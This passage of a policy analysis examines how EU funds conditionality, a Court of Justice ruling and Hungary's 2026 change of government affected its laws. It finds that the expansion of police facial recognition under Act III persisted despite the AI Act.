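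There is no sign that the Commission ever opened a case against Hungary under the AI Act. *Hungary* (Wahl, 2025), an earlier chronology, lists a new Commission proceeding over media law in December 2025 but none over facial recognition. The chronology for 2026 also lists none over facial recognition up to mid-August. After the change of government, ECNL still described Hungary's use of the technology as "unchallenged". The Commission may have thought the facts too uncertain, because whether Hungary had breached the Act depended on how fast the police worked. It may also have preferred to wait for the ruling in C-769/22, which could remove the ban on marches without anyone having to define "real-time".

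The second route is withholding money, since EU law attaches conditions to some of the funds that member states receive. The EU was withholding billions from Hungary, mainly over corruption, the independence of its institutions and fundamental rights. On 29 May 2026 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, announced that €16.4 billion could be unlocked if Hungary carried out the necessary reforms. That is more than 450 times the largest fine the AI Act allows against a public body.

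The EU was already withholding money from Hungary for other reasons when Orbán's government passed Act III, and none of the conditions in Wahl's chronologies concerned facial recognition. A penalty deters a particular breach only if committing that breach makes the penalty larger, or ending it makes the penalty smaller. If a government loses €10 billion for ten breaches and would still lose €10 billion for eleven, the eleventh costs it nothing. The freeze's failure to stop Act III is therefore weaker evidence against the enforcement account than it seems.

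The new government responded quickly to the money. On 23 June 2026 parliament passed amendments that the government had submitted because of the EU funds, including stricter rules on politicians' asset declarations (Bódog, 2026, *Megszavazták a gyűlöletkeltő politikai reklámok visszaszorítását, a közmédia átalakítását*). In July the EU approved Hungary's revised recovery plan and its entry into the European Public Prosecutor's Office, which investigates fraud against the EU budget. Both were steps towards unlocking the funds, according to Xinhua's *Hungarian parliament approves legislation on creation of national asset recovery office* (2026).

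There is a selection effect here too, because Tisza had campaigned against corruption and would have passed some of these laws without the money. The money probably affected their timing and details more than their direction. Still, the order in which parliament acted suggests that the money had some influence.

| Rule | Outside pressure | What parliament did |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-corruption and transparency rules | Billions in frozen funds | Amended them in June 2026 |
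| Child protection law | Judgment of the Court of Justice, with fines possible later | Amended it in October 2026 |
| Facial recognition for all petty offences | Letters and legal analysis from campaigners | No repeal reported |

Fixing corruption laws before facial recognition could simply reflect the priorities of the new government's voters, but the enforcement account predicts the same order.

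### How much one country can show

Hungary's law shows that a government can legislate against the evident purpose of an AI rule even when the rule is binding, applies directly and is backed by a court that can fine states. It doesn't show how often that happens, because a ministry that quietly dropped a plan for live face scans after reading Article 5 would probably not have made the news.

Evidence from one country also cannot separate the effects of events that happened together. Within seven weeks Hungary had an election, a court ruling, a new prime minister and an offer of €16.4 billion. To tell their effects apart, a researcher would need a country that lost a similar case and kept its government, or one that changed its government without losing a case. Hungary before April 2026 is partly an example of the first, since MEPs complained in 2025 that the Orbán government was not carrying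 out judgments of the European courts. This suggests the election was the most important single cause of the changes in 2026, although the ruling probably determined which law parliament had to change.

The case shows less about the AI Act than campaigners hoped when they called it the first real test. No court ruled on what "real-time" means, and no authority established how the police had used the system. The one part of Act III that Article 5 might have changed, the extension of facial recognition, outlasted the government that introduced it. It was still in force on 18 June 2026, when the Hungarian Helsinki Committee and other organisations asked parliament to restore the narrower rules that applied before April 2025. In September, Human Rights Watch warned in *Reforms to Hungary's Anti-LGBT Laws Welcome, but More to Do* (2026) that the job was "not finished". *The Hungarian parliament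 scraps Orbán’s anti-LGBTQ measures* (Thorpe, 2026) reported that activists were still calling for changes to other laws from the Orbán years after the October vote.

The October vote was on the child protection law, and Hungarian police can no longer easily ban a Pride march for showing homosexuality to children. It is unclear whether parliament has dealt with facial recognition since. If it has not, police can still search the country's identity photographs to identify a jaywalker.
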